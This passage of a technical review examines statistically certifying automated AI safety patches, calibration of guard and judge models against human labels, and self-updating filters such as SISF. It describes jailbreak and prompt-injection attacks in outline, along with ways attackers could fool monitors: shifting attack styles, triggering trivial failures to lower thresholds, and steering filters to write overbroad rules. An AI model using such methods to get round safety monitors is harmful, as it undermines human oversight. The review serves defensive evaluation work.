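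Those numbers are minimums. If one of the audited patches turns out to be bad, the number needed for a 1% limit rises from 299 to 473. Only patches above the threshold count, so if 40% of patches score that high, the team has to label about 750 to get 299 that count. If auditors miss 30% of bad patches, as in the earlier examples, finding no bad patches is weaker evidence, and the team needs 427 above the threshold instead of 299.

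A pipeline can also fail the test even though its true failure rate is within the limit. If that rate is 0.5%, half the limit, the pipeline has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 audits without a failure.

In the cost calculation, a new checkpoint was worth shipping without review only if its chance of being good exceeded 0.996. Certifying a failure rate below 0.4% would take 748 audited checkpoints with no failures. Probably no developer has that many, let alone that many comparable ones. The required number is much easier to reach for filter rules, which a pipeline may write by the hundred.

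### Some cases always have to go to people

More labels can't help if too many of the patches are bad to begin with. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the smallest share of cases that any method must defer:

minimum deferral = (μ − α) / (M − α)

where μ is the failure rate before any filtering, α is the target, and M is the largest loss that a single case can cause. If 30% of patches are bad, the target is 5% and a bad patch counts as a loss of 1, the minimum is 0.25/0.95, or about 26%.

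If 30 of 100 patches are bad, even a router that defers only bad ones has to defer 27 to bring the share of bad patches among the rest below 5%. After 26 deferrals, 4 of the remaining 74 are bad, which is 5.4%.

Using a real score also means deferring some good patches, so it takes more deferrals than this. In one of Kotte's tests, a mid-sized open model answered 34% of trivia questions wrongly. To reach a 15% error target, it had to defer at least 22% of the questions, and in practice it deferred 35%. If a score carries no information, the only safe policy is to defer everything.

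A team can apply the formula before building a router. If reviewers have time for only 20% of patches and 30% of the patches are bad, no confidence score can bring the failure rate down to 5%. The team would have to improve the patch writer until at most 24% of patches were bad, or even fewer if the score is imperfect.

Kotte also tried to certify 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target. The most successful of the three main methods certified 80, nearly all on a simple data-extraction task where the models rarely failed. None of the 80 exceeded its target on the test data under stable conditions.

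### One gate, four actions

In *Taming Variability*, Pang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a gate that uses a single score to choose between four actions. It ships an answer that scores high enough, and otherwise abstains, asks the model for another answer, or escalates the case. They set the threshold by conformal risk control, which adds one imaginary failure to the record as a safety margin. With 99 labelled patches and a 5% limit, a team using the simplest form of this method would choose the lowest threshold that releases no more than four bad patches, because four plus the imaginary failure is 5% of 100.

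This limit applies to the share of all patches that are bad and get shipped, not to the failure rate among shipped patches. Out of 1,000 patches, a 5% limit allows 50 bad releases. If the gate ships 800 patches, at most about 6% of those are bad, but if it ships 100, half of them could be. A team that cares about the patches users receive should ask for a limit on the failure rate among shipped patches, which Jung and colleagues' method provides.

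Pang and colleagues tested the gate on question answering, measuring how far answers strayed from the facts. At a limit of 0.20, a fixed cut-off on a judge's score led to shipped answers that strayed 9% less than unshipped ones. Calibrating the threshold on the same kind of score raised this difference to 47%, and scoring each answer by its agreement with the model's other answers raised it to 86%. Agreement is a risky score for patches, though, because a model can make the same mistake every time, as happened with Saketos and colleagues' medical questions.

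Retries can also undermine the certificate. Suppose a bad patch has a 10% chance of scoring above the threshold. If the writer makes five independent attempts and all of them are bad, the chance that at least one gets through is 41%. A threshold calibrated on first drafts doesn't account for this, so teams should calibrate on labelled examples taken from the end of the whole loop, including retries.

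### Certifying a single patch

A threshold covers a whole population of patches, whereas *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* certifies one patch at a time, where the patch is the system prompt that turns a general-purpose model into a guard. The method tests the prompts themselves because there may be no score to threshold. Such a guard may output only "block" or "allow", and many hosted models don't expose the probabilities behind their outputs.

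In its simpler version, called CPS, an optimiser writes 20 candidate prompts from one set of examples. Each candidate then screens a separate set of labelled attacks, and CPS calculates an upper bound on the share it misses. It discards every prompt whose bound is above the chosen cap and picks the remaining one that lets the most harmless requests through. Because any of the 20 candidates could pass by luck, CPS divides δ by 20. With a 10% cap and δ = 0.1, this raises the requirement for each candidate from catching 22 attacks out of 22 to catching 51 out of 51.

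CPS returns nothing if none of its 20 prompts is good enough. CRISP, the other version, uses the test results to write better prompts, aiming either to catch more attacks or to block fewer harmless requests. This would normally make the test unreliable, since the search could tailor the prompts to those particular attacks. CRISP avoids this by giving the search only restricted, rounded results and stopping once it uses up a fixed allowance of them.

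In 12 tests on prompt injection (hiding instructions for a model in the text it reads), CPS found a certifiable prompt in eight and CRISP in all 12. Every certified prompt stayed within its cap on new attacks from the same source. In a tougher check on 50 fresh splits of one dataset, with a cap of 20%, CRISP certified a prompt in 49, and all 49 stayed under the cap.

The caps were loose, ranging from 10% to 30% of attacks missed, and tightening them blocked many more harmless requests. With GPT-4o mini as the guard, lowering CRISP's cap from 30% to 10% on one dataset cut the share of harmless requests that got through from 86% to 58%. Few operators would accept a filter that blocks 42% of harmless requests.

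Even so, this approach avoids the shortage of labels that makes thresholds hard to certify, because its examples are requests rather than patches. A developer will never have 748 audited checkpoints, but it can easily run 748 attacks against one checkpoint. The result applies only to that checkpoint and to attacks like those tested, so the developer has to repeat the test for each new checkpoint.

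### Why attackers break the guarantee

All these certificates assume exchangeability, which means that if the labelled and new cases were pooled, every ordering of them would be equally likely. If this holds, the labelled cases are a fair sample of the new ones, just as the top half of a shuffled deck is a fair sample of the bottom half.

Attackers break the assumption that new cases come from the same distribution as the audited sample. Say a team audits 299 filter rules against plainly worded requests and finds no failures. Attackers notice that plain wording no longer works and start to split requests across several messages. The pipeline now has to write rules for a kind of failure that was not in the sample, and it may be much worse at this. The calculation was correct, but it applies to attacks that people have stopped using because the patches worked.

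Milder changes may do no harm. Jung and colleagues chose thresholds using answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on answers from others. The system still met its target in more than 90% of runs, though it decided slightly fewer cases.

Larger changes in the data can make thresholds fail badly. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset with a target of 10% errors, then used them on another, for example moving from news articles to social media posts. The fixed threshold missed the target in 14 of 16 such transfers. In the other two, it met the target but deferred nearly everything.

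A more realistic test of the certified prompts allowed up to 100 reworded versions of each attack. The best prompt, certified at 10%, missed no more than 7% of attacks, while a prompt from an ordinary optimiser missed about 80%. This is encouraging, but the certificate doesn't cover repeated attempts, and the test used only 30 attacks. Two missed attacks in 30 are consistent with a true miss rate of nearly 20%.

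### Three remedies

Reweighting counts old cases more heavily if they resemble the new ones. It suits a change in the proportions of cases. For example, if checkpoints rise from 10% of patches to 50%, each audited checkpoint can count for more. But reweighting can't help if the record contains nothing like the new attack. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, found that a guarantee designed to hold for 90% of questions held for only 74% once an attacker could sway the model's confidence. Reweighting by question can't correct this, because the attacker doesn't change the questions. Reweighting can't avoid the minimum deferral either.

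An adaptive threshold changes after every result. With a 5% limit and a step size of 0.02, a bad release raises the threshold by 0.019 and a good one lowers it by 0.001, so the threshold holds steady when one release in 20 is bad. This works well for slow drift. When Kotte calibrated on the earlier part of a dataset and tested on the later part, a fixed threshold missed the target in 15 of 25 cases and an adaptive one missed it in one. But on the 16 transfers between datasets, the adaptive threshold failed 14 times, as often as the fixed one, and none of seven step sizes did better.

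One problem is that, in the version Kotte tested, the rule counts a deferred case as a success, so a system that ships half its cases can have twice the target failure rate among those it ships. The limit is also a long-run average. Over 1,000 patches, a 5% limit allows 50 bad ones, and all 50 could come in the first week. An attacker might exploit the rule by triggering 50 failures that are trivial to fix, which would lower the threshold by 0.05 before the real attack.

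Continuous monitoring is more cautious. It keeps a running total for each threshold, like the bankroll of a gambler betting that the failure rate is below the limit. The total starts at 1, grows a little with each good patch and shrinks a lot with each bad one. If the failure rate were above the limit, the chance of the total ever reaching 20 would be at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore check the total after every patch and start using the threshold once it reaches 20.

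In a simple version for a 5% limit, each good patch adds about 2.6% to the total and each bad one halves it. The total reaches 20 after 116 good patches in a row. A single test at the end would need only 59, but this method needs more because the results can be checked at any time.

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) compared ten methods, including such a monitor, in 16 settings with adversarial shifts. Only the monitor stayed within the error limit in every setting without refusing to act in any of them. Kotte's monitor also broke no limits on the 16 transfers, but only because it deferred almost every case. Deferring was right, since the models were wrong on 40% to 84% of cases and the target was 10%. When the target was achievable, it released 65% to 97% of cases.

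For a safety team, then, a monitor works mainly as an alarm. It can stop automatic release when conditions change, but reviewers still have to handle every patch it holds back, probably during an attack.

Both monitors also depend on quick and reliable verdicts. Khosravi and Huo assume an automatic checker that marks every output as right or wrong, such as a rule about drug doses. A patch pipeline can replay the original attack automatically but has no such checker for related attacks or for damage the patch causes elsewhere.

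### Errors that nobody sees

Methods for shifting conditions usually assume that the correct answer is revealed after every prediction, as *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) notes. A pipeline that ships patches by confidence score learns the correct answer only for the patches it defers to human review, but the certificate is supposed to limit the failure rate of the patches it ships.

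Kotte proves that there is no guarantee against arbitrary change even in the opposite arrangement, where the team learns the outcomes of shipped cases only. The system has to decide before it sees the result, so an adversary can make the first shipped case bad. A team that sees the outcomes of deferred cases only has less information, because a shipped failure might never appear in its data.

In a simulation, *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (2026) found that an adaptive threshold stayed almost exactly on target in the recorded data while drifting further and further from the target on the cases that were not recorded. A dashboard built on the recorded cases would not have shown the drift.

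The remedy is to audit a random sample of shipped patches. If a team ships 600 patches and audits each with a probability of 10%, it will check about 60. If three of those are bad, the team estimates that 30 of the 600 are bad, or 5%, because each audited patch stands for ten. With only 60 audits, the true rate could still be as high as 12%.

The audit rate can differ between patches, as long as the team records it. Suppose the team audits half its shipped checkpoints and 5% of its filter rules, and finds two bad checkpoints and one bad rule. Each bad checkpoint counts for two and the bad rule for 20, so the team estimates 24 bad patches. Most of these are probably rules, even though the audit found more bad checkpoints. *PinSieve* (2026), a production system that screens content for quality, estimates its miss rate this way. It also limits extreme weights, since a single failure in a group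 with a 1% audit rate would otherwise count for 100.

The weights work only if auditors sample patches at random and at the recorded rates. If they also pick patches that look odd to them, without recording why, the estimate will be wrong by an unknown amount.

A team can also use audit results to adjust the threshold over time. *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) describes a rule that divides the step size by the probability of observing the correct answer, so a 10% audit rate makes every step ten times larger. In the earlier example, one bad patch found in an audit would raise the threshold by 0.19, from 0.90 to above 1, and stop automatic release. The team can choose a smaller step, but the threshold would then adjust more slowly to a new attack.

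If auditors correct every error they find, random auditing can guarantee a low error rate without any confidence score. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) uses this as a baseline in its tests, which include safety verification. To keep uncorrected errors to 5% of all decisions, a team audits a random 95% of them. On average, the remaining 5% stays within the limit even if all of those decisions are wrong. This saves little work, and auditing less than 95% while keeping the guarantee depends on how well the score separates good decisions from bad ones.

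Audits also take time, and their results go out of date. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) discusses this problem in payment fraud, where the truth about a case may emerge long after the decision. Past audits can justify automation today only under some assumption that connects the old risk to the current one. A team that ships 50 patches a week and audits 10% of them gets five results a week, so it would need 60 weeks to collect 299 results. Few attackers will use the same methods for that long. Auditing every shipped patch would cut the wait to six weeks, but people would again be reviewing every patch, though without delaying its release.

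## Benchmark audits: confidence scores compared with human labels

A new pipeline has no audited patches to use for setting a threshold, so it has to rely on the confidence scores of its judges and guard models. Researchers have checked such scores against human labels of the same prompts and responses. Nearly all of this work is about whether a failure is real.

### Where the number comes from

A guard model usually answers with a single word, such as "safe" or "unsafe". To choose between them it computes a number for each word, called a logit, and the logits convert into probabilities:

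P(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

The confidence score is the probability of the chosen word, so with two options it is never below 0.5. If the provider hides the logits, a team can ask the model for a numeric confidence, repeat the question and count how often the answers match, or ask several judges and count how many agree.

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of confidence score on JudgeBench: token probabilities, stated numbers and agreement over ten samples. JudgeBench has 350 pairs of answers, one correct and one subtly wrong, mostly to questions in subjects like mathematics and coding. GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) was 39% with stated numbers, 45% with token probabilities and 47% with agreement. The choice of judge affected ECE more than the choice of score did. With stated numbers, Qwen3-235B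 had an ECE of 12% and picked the correct answer 77% of the time, while GPT-4o was right only half the time. In general, the more accurate judges were also better calibrated.

*ObjexMT* (Kim, Ha and colleagues, 2025) tested stated confidence on a task closer to red teaming. Six models read 2,817 conversations in which someone tried to get harmful material out of a chatbot over several turns, and had to name the person's real goal. Among answers with a stated confidence of 0.90 or more, Claude Sonnet 4 was wrong 14.9% of the time, the lowest rate of the six, and Qwen3-235B was wrong 47.7% of the time. Claude's error rate is about the same as in the earlier example, where a score of 0.97 really meant 0.85 and the difference doubled the expected loss.

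The true error rates may be higher still, because GPT-4.1 marked the answers, and it accepted about 18% more than people did on the 300 that both marked. On average, the models found the goal in 81% of conversations written by people but in only 24% of those generated by software, the kind that automated red teaming produces.

### Guard models in 2024

The usual baseline for guard models is *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which tested nine open guard models on twelve public benchmarks and took confidence from token probabilities. For Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, most predictions had a confidence above 90%. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for responses (MD-Judge). These averages hide large differences between benchmarks. Llama Guard's ECE,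 for example, was 9% on one set of prompts and 68% on another.

On prompts that contained jailbreak attacks, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 34.9%. Most of that ECE came from underconfidence, meaning verdicts that were right more often than their confidence suggested. An F1 of 92.8% means that at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong. Overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than this error rate, because even a guard that always reports 100% confidence is overconfident only by its error rate. Underconfidence must therefore account for at least 21 of the 34.9 points.

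Underconfidence is the less dangerous error for a router, since it sends correct verdicts to human reviewers instead of shipping wrong ones. But if a team set its threshold on ordinary prompts, where WildGuard was overconfident, its review queue could fill up as soon as an attack began.

Calibration also depended on which model wrote the response. WildGuard's ECE was 9% on responses from Qwen and 37% on those from Koala, another open model. A new checkpoint may also change the style of responses, so a guard that was well calibrated for the old checkpoint needs to be tested again.

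Liu and colleagues also found that when guards are supposed to classify a response, their scores depend partly on the request. The researchers replaced responses with a single space, which is harmless. Llama Guard 3 gave the blank response a 63% chance of being safe after a harmless request, but 16% after a harmful one. If a patch made a model return nothing to harmful requests, such a guard would probably score the blank responses as unsafe, and the patch would appear to have failed.

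### What attacks do to judges

Developers often report that their judges agree closely with people. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Coin Flip for Safety* that those checks use different material from what judges score in red teaming. Attacks distort the wording of responses, each attacked model has its own style, and some harms, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to recognise than others.

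To test this, the researchers put 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, to four open models using direct prompting and four attacks: GCG, GCG-REINFORCE, Best-of-N and PAIR. A judge called StrongREJECT screened the outputs. The researchers labelled 2,370 of the flagged outputs, and hired labellers who had passed a ten-question quiz labelled another 4,272, for a total of 6,642. Labellers scored each output from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and 3 or more counted as harmful. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments, they agreed with 95% on whether the output was harmful.

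People judged only 1,437 of the flagged outputs (22%) harmful. The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless outputs, as its own counts show. A pipeline that patched every output in this sample would write more than three needless patches for each useful one. The labels also favored StrongREJECT, because they recorded whether the model tried to comply, not whether its instructions would work.

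The researchers then tested four other judges on a sample of 2,746 outputs, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On average the judges did only slightly better. HarmBench's classifier was right on 45% of the directly prompted outputs from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from Gemma-27B. A different threshold would not have helped much. The AUROC of one judge, JailJudge, on Llama-3.1-8B's outputs ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack.

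These results apply only to outputs that StrongREJECT had already flagged. Most of the easy cases, such as plain refusals, never reached the labellers, so near-chance accuracy does not describe how the judges perform on ordinary traffic. The audit also can't measure how many harmful outputs StrongREJECT missed. Flagged outputs still matter a great deal for a patch pipeline because they are the ones that lead to patches. A team that adds a second judge to confirm the first one's flags will be using it on this same kind of output.

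False alarms also accumulate over a long search. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 harmless outputs is 63%, and an automated search may make thousands of attempts. Schwinn and colleagues corrected attack success rates by multiplying them by the share of flagged outputs that were actually harmful. In one comparison, this correction moved Best-of-N from the most successful attack to the least successful. They recommend collecting several flagged outputs for a request before concluding that the model has failed.

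A team could also limit automation to the kinds of harm that judges recognise well. When Schwinn and colleagues kept only the 41 requests on which the judges did best, average accuracy rose to 70%. That is still low for releasing fixes without review, and it is probably an overestimate, because they chose the requests and measured the improvement on the same data.

### When judges agree

Agreement between judges looks like a safer signal than any single score. Schwinn and colleagues measured it as

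agreement = 1 − H(p)

where p is the share of judges that call an output harmful and H is the binary entropy, which is 1 for an even split and 0 for a unanimous verdict. Three votes out of four give an agreement of only 0.19. On several of the harmful requests, the judges agreed almost perfectly and were consistently wrong.

The four judges often make mistakes on the same outputs. One judge was right on 54% of all outputs but on only 17% of those the other three got wrong. If the judges made mistakes independently, its accuracy would have stayed near 54%. Labelling errors may explain part of the drop, since a wrong human label makes every judge look wrong.

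Agreement between repeated answers from one judge has a different weakness. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had LLM judges read records of what AI agents did and decide whether each agent had followed a written safety policy. They then reworded the policy without changing its meaning. Three annotators had to agree that each rewrite kept the same scope, exceptions and four other features. The researchers also repeated identical questions to measure how often a verdict changed by chance.

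Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy changed 9.1% more of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts than this noise did. Across all the equivalent rewrites, the excess ranged from 1.1% to 7.6% for four small judges, and all but the lowest figure were statistically significant. In one example, an agent correctly refused an illegal request. The judge labeled the refusal unsafe in every run with the original policy, but safe after an irrelevant exception was moved to the front. A confidence score based on repeating the original question would therefore have been 100% for the wrong verdict.

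Under equivalent wording, 18% to 43% of the changed verdicts were on clear cases. That share could be larger in normal use, because half of the cases in this part of the test were ambiguous, compared with about a tenth in the full benchmark.

The judges mostly changed their verdicts on different cases, with an overlap below 20% for every pair. A panel of judges could therefore catch many errors caused by wording, and one judge that reads several versions of the policy might too. Either approach would catch few of the mistakes that Schwinn and colleagues found judges had in common.

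### Graders that miss successful attacks

The judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* faced a sample full of false alarms, but some graders miss real cases. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight AI graders sort the same responses into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. In 900 responses from Gemma-3-12B under attack, the reference grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found 128 cases of compliance. Llama-3.1-8B found none, yet it agreed with the reference on 78% of the responses. That agreement means little, because a program that always answered "refusal" would have agreed with the reference on 72%.

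Llama-3.1-8B labelled most of the missing cases as evasions, and small graders from three other developers made the same kind of mistake. When Bin Safi took the majority of three answers from each of three small graders, their compliance counts changed by at most three. A confidence score based on repeated answers would probably have been high for many of these errors.

No confidence threshold can catch this kind of error, because a failure that the grader misses never leads to a patch. The same grader is also useless for testing patches, because it would report almost no successful attacks even after a patch that did nothing.

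Bin Safi's remedy is to publish how many responses each grader puts in each class. The original rule flags a grader if another grader puts at least 10% of responses in some class and the flagged grader puts no more than a third as many there. This costs nothing and needs no human labels, but it needs enough successful attacks. On another set of responses, no grader found more than 8.6% compliance, so the rule did not apply. A good patch should lower compliance to such levels, so a team should check its grader on responses collected before the patch.

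The reference grader missed cases of compliance too. Human labels on about 90 responses from each of two sets imply compliance rates of 27% and 28%, compared with the reference grader's 17% and 15% on the same responses. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, also found that attack success rates depend heavily on the judge, even for identical replies. If a team changes its judge and its patch at the same time, it can't tell which one changed the attack success rate.

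### Does confidence give any warning?

A judge that makes mistakes could still be useful if its confidence dropped when it was likely to be wrong. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, checked this on a small scale. One classifier judged replies from 12 models under attack, and one person re-checked about 80 replies per model. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.71 to 0.91.

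Across 12 models, the classifier's average confidence on each model correlated weakly with kappa (r = 0.31, not significant). With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.75. Because the comparison uses averages across models, it also doesn't show whether a verdict at 0.95 is more reliable than one at 0.60 on the same model, which is what matters for routing.

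There is firmer evidence that the judge agreed less with human labels as attack success rose (r = −0.96), so it was least reliable on the models that most needed patching. Model size may explain some of this, since the weakest models were small and often gave incoherent replies. Whatever the cause, a successful patch makes a model easier to judge, so the attack success rates measured before and after it contain different amounts of error.

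Even a perfect patch may not bring the measured attack success rate to zero. The type of judge Pal used wrongly flags about 12% of harmless responses on its own validation set. If that rate held after a perfect patch, about 12% of attacks would still seem to succeed. Pal expects far fewer mistakes on plain refusals, which are easier to judge than borderline replies. But a team should measure the judge's false-positive rate on its own model before concluding that a patch has failed.

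### Repairs to calibration

Liu and colleagues tried three ways to correct a guard's scores without retraining it. One of them, temperature scaling, divides the logits by a number T, chosen to fit a labelled sample. If the logit for "unsafe" is 4 higher than the logit for "safe", the guard's confidence is 0.98. With T = 2, the difference falls to 2 and the confidence falls to 0.88.

Contextual calibration needs no labels. The team gives the guard a blank input, records the probability of each answer, and divides each later probability by the matching one. Llama Guard 2 assigned "safe" a probability of 0.989 on a blank prompt, so it is heavily biased towards "safe". Suppose it gives a real prompt 0.80 for safe and 0.20 for unsafe. Dividing by 0.989 and 0.011 gives 0.81 and 18.2, and rescaling these to add up to 1 gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.96, which reverses the verdict. Batch calibration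 is similar but uses the average over a batch of unlabelled cases instead of a blank input.

The table shows the average ECE for four of the guards.

| Guard and task | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2, prompts | 22.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% | 24.1% |
| WildGuard, prompts | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% | 21.3% |
| HarmBench-Mistral, responses | 17.8% | 14.6% | 26.5% | 19.0% |
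| MD-Judge, responses | 11.4% | 14.5% | 33.3% | 14.6% |

Temperature scaling was the safest choice but usually helped only a little. The researchers fitted the temperature on one small dataset and used it on all the others, roughly as a team would if it calibrated on old attacks and then faced new ones. Contextual calibration improved most guards' calibration on prompts but made several guards' calibration much worse on responses. None of the methods brought any guard's average ECE below 10%.

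None of these calibration methods improves the ranking of cases either. Temperature scaling changes no verdicts and keeps the cases in the same order, so AUROC stays the same. With two possible answers, contextual and batch calibration multiply the odds of "unsafe" by a fixed factor. This can change some verdicts and which cases look uncertain enough to defer, because it moves the line between safe and unsafe. But within a batch, the cases keep the same order from most to least likely to be harmful.

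This matters most for judges like JailJudge, whose AUROC was close to 0.5 on some attacks. At best, calibration would make such a judge assign every flagged output about the same probability of being harmful, roughly 22%.

### Repairs to ranking

Better ranking requires new information about each case. Jung and colleagues, whose thresholds came with statistical guarantees, obtained it by simulating annotators. They had the judge answer several times, each time after seeing a few examples of one person's judgements, and based its confidence on how much the answers agreed. This improved both calibration and ranking when the judge predicted which of two texts people would prefer. The method may work less well on jailbreaks, since Bin Safi's small graders gave much the same wrong answers each time, although those graders were not shown examples of people's judgements.

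Tian and colleagues had another model read several judges' verdicts and reasons, and report that this improved both accuracy and calibration. They too tested on general questions, not harmful outputs. If all the judges misread an attack the same way, their reasons may make the mistake more persuasive.

Changing the judge model can greatly increase the number of compliant responses detected. In Bin Safi's first set of responses, the reference identified 152 cases of compliance. Llama-3.1-8B detected 8 of them, while gpt-oss-20b, an open model that reasons before it answers, detected 151. Bin Safi suggests that the reasoning helps, but did not test the same judge with and without it.

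Newer models may be better judges, but the published evidence is thin. Weng and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-sol, a frontier model from 2026, changed its verdicts no more often when given an equivalent policy than when it reread the same one. Of the changes it did make, 31% were on clear cases. A stable judge can also be wrong, and this test did not measure calibration. No audit appears to have compared the confidence of the strongest late-2026 models with human labels on jailbreak outputs.

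### Judging remedies instead of outputs

Judging outputs perfectly would still not show which remedy to choose. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests a related skill, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart.

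Scores from other researchers favoured the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, which is only narrowly above chance because the uncertainty on 92 pairs is about ten percentage points either way. The other models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which got only 48% right at its lowest effort setting. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol scored near chance despite being among the best models on general tests of AI agents, so skill at other work does not guarantee good judgement of safety proposals.

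The models' probabilities also changed with the order of the proposals. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the same two proposals could shift a model's preference by up to 25 percentage points. A router with a threshold of 0.8 might therefore accept a proposal that scores 0.90 in one order but send it to a person if it scores 0.65 in the other.

A research proposal is much harder to judge than a filter rule, which a team can run, so the benchmark is a better guide to open-ended decisions, such as whether to retrain a model or put another filter around it, than to decisions about filter rules. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models in *TASTE* had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion.

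The study also tested human confidence. Before discussion, researchers agreed with colleagues outside their pair on 53% of comparisons, which is close to chance. After discussion, they agreed on 49%. When a researcher was still strongly confident after discussion, agreement was 68%, but only 65 of 353 comparisons met that condition. A team that acted only on those judgements would have left 82% of comparisons undecided.

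## Experiments on AI systems: do automatically written fixes hold up?

A team can test a safety patch directly by installing it, attacking the system again to see which attacks still succeed, and sending ordinary requests to count how many the patch blocks. Since 2024, several research groups have run such tests on patches written by software. Most of the patches worked well against the attack that prompted them but less well against unfamiliar ones. Few of the tests provide much evidence about how the patches affect ordinary users.

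### A filter that writes its own rules

The lock-picking rule came from the Self-Improving Safety Framework (SISF), which uses no confidence threshold. In Slater's system, a filter that starts with no rules screens prompts before they reach a language model, and a judge, GPT-4o, checks each answer before the user sees it. If the judge finds an answer harmful, SISF withholds it and asks GPT-4 Turbo to write a new filter rule, which takes effect immediately. People can review the rules on a dashboard and switch off bad ones, but only after they take effect.

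The writer model chooses between two kinds of rule. A pattern rule looks for certain words close together, like the one about locks. A similarity rule converts the original prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and blocks any new prompt whose numbers are close enough to the original's.

Slater ran five trials with AdvBench, a public set of 520 direct harmful requests, on a version of Mistral-7B without safety training. SISF wrote about 240 rules per trial. On average, 0.27% of the requests led to a harmful answer that reached the user, with between zero and two such requests in each trial. Slater then tried the rules on 260 harmless prompts, and they blocked 4.38%.

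In a separate test, SISF learned from half of the harmful requests and then handled the other half with its rules frozen. The rules blocked 178 of the 260 unseen requests (68.5%), the judge caught another 81, and one got through. Only 45 of the 159 rules (28.3%) fired on any unseen request. The other 114 added no protection in this test, though any of them could still block a harmless prompt.

Pattern rules blocked more harmful requests than similarity rules did, but they also blocked more harmless prompts. When Slater allowed only pattern rules, they blocked 279 of the 520 harmful requests and 5% of the harmless prompts. Similarity rules alone blocked 36 harmful requests and no harmless prompts. An operator could probably release similarity rules without review at little risk to ordinary users, but these rules wouldn't stop many attacks.

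### What the 0.27% measures

Slater points out that the attack success rate would stay low even without the rules, because the judge would still block harmful answers. The 0.27% is therefore mostly due to the judge. The rules mainly save time and money, since they check a prompt in about 15 milliseconds, while the judge takes about a second. For a pipeline that ships rules without a judge, the more relevant figure is the 31.5% of unseen requests that got past the rules.

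The same judge triggers the rules and measures attack success. If it misclassifies a harmful answer as safe, that answer may neither produce a rule nor count as a successful attack. Slater checked the judge on 400 cases, and it caught all 200 harmful ones. With only 200 harmful cases, the true miss rate could still be as high as 1.5%, several times the reported attack success rate. The harmful answers were also simulated, so they may have been easier to recognise than the distorted outputs that real attacks produce.

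The requests were also easy, because AdvBench's harmful requests are direct and don't use codes or conversations that build up over several turns. Both halves of the split test came from this set, so the 68.5% measures how well the rules handle more requests of the same kind.

### Four needless rules for each useful one

The judge wrongly flagged 8 of the 200 harmless cases, a false positive rate of 4%. Slater reports the judge's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, as 96% (200 out of 208). But half the cases in the check were harmful, and harmful cases are usually far rarer in normal use.

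Suppose 1% of 10,000 conversations are harmful. The judge flags all 100 of those and 4% of the other 9,900, which is 396. Only 100 of its 496 flags are correct, so its precision is about 20%.

| Share of traffic that is harmful | Precision | Needless alarms per correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96% | 0.04 |
| 10% | 74% | 0.4 |
| 1% | 20% | 4 |
| 0.1% | 2.4% | 40 |

These figures are rough because the 4% is based on only eight errors. The true rate could plausibly be from 1.7% to 7.7%, which would mean a precision of 37% to 12% when 1% of traffic is harmful.

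SISF writes a rule for every alarm, so at that level it would write most of its rules in response to harmless conversations. The experiments could not show this because SISF learned only from harmful requests and was tested on harmless prompts afterwards. The 4.38% therefore probably understates the harm to ordinary users. It also leaves out the harmless answers that the judge withholds. If those are 4% of what passes the filter, users would get no answer to about 8% of their harmless requests in total.

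False alarms would harm some users more than others. The judge's eight came from harmless questions about sensitive subjects such as sex, hate speech and violence. Rules based on them would tend to block more questions about the same subjects, which could be a serious problem for a health service or a history teacher.

SISF never deletes a rule, so the damage would build up. Slater suggests retiring rules that no longer match any traffic. This would remove useless rules but not overbroad ones, which match a lot of traffic.

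### How an attacker could use the patches

Slater warns that an attacker could get SISF to write overbroad rules. For example, someone might send a bank's chatbot dozens of requests for help with fraud, all mentioning overdrafts. If the writer model treats "overdraft" as part of the pattern, its rule will block customers' ordinary questions about overdrafts. Slater did not test this kind of attack, and the main protection is someone noticing the rule on the dashboard.

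The lock-picking rule was too broad even without an attacker's influence. Another of SISF's rules is also too broad and would stop a traveller from asking whether pilots can bypass airport security.

*GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence that regularly, such as every week, searches for newly published jailbreak datasets and adds their contents to its knowledge bases without human intervention. Anyone who publishes such a dataset might therefore be able to influence what the defence blocks.

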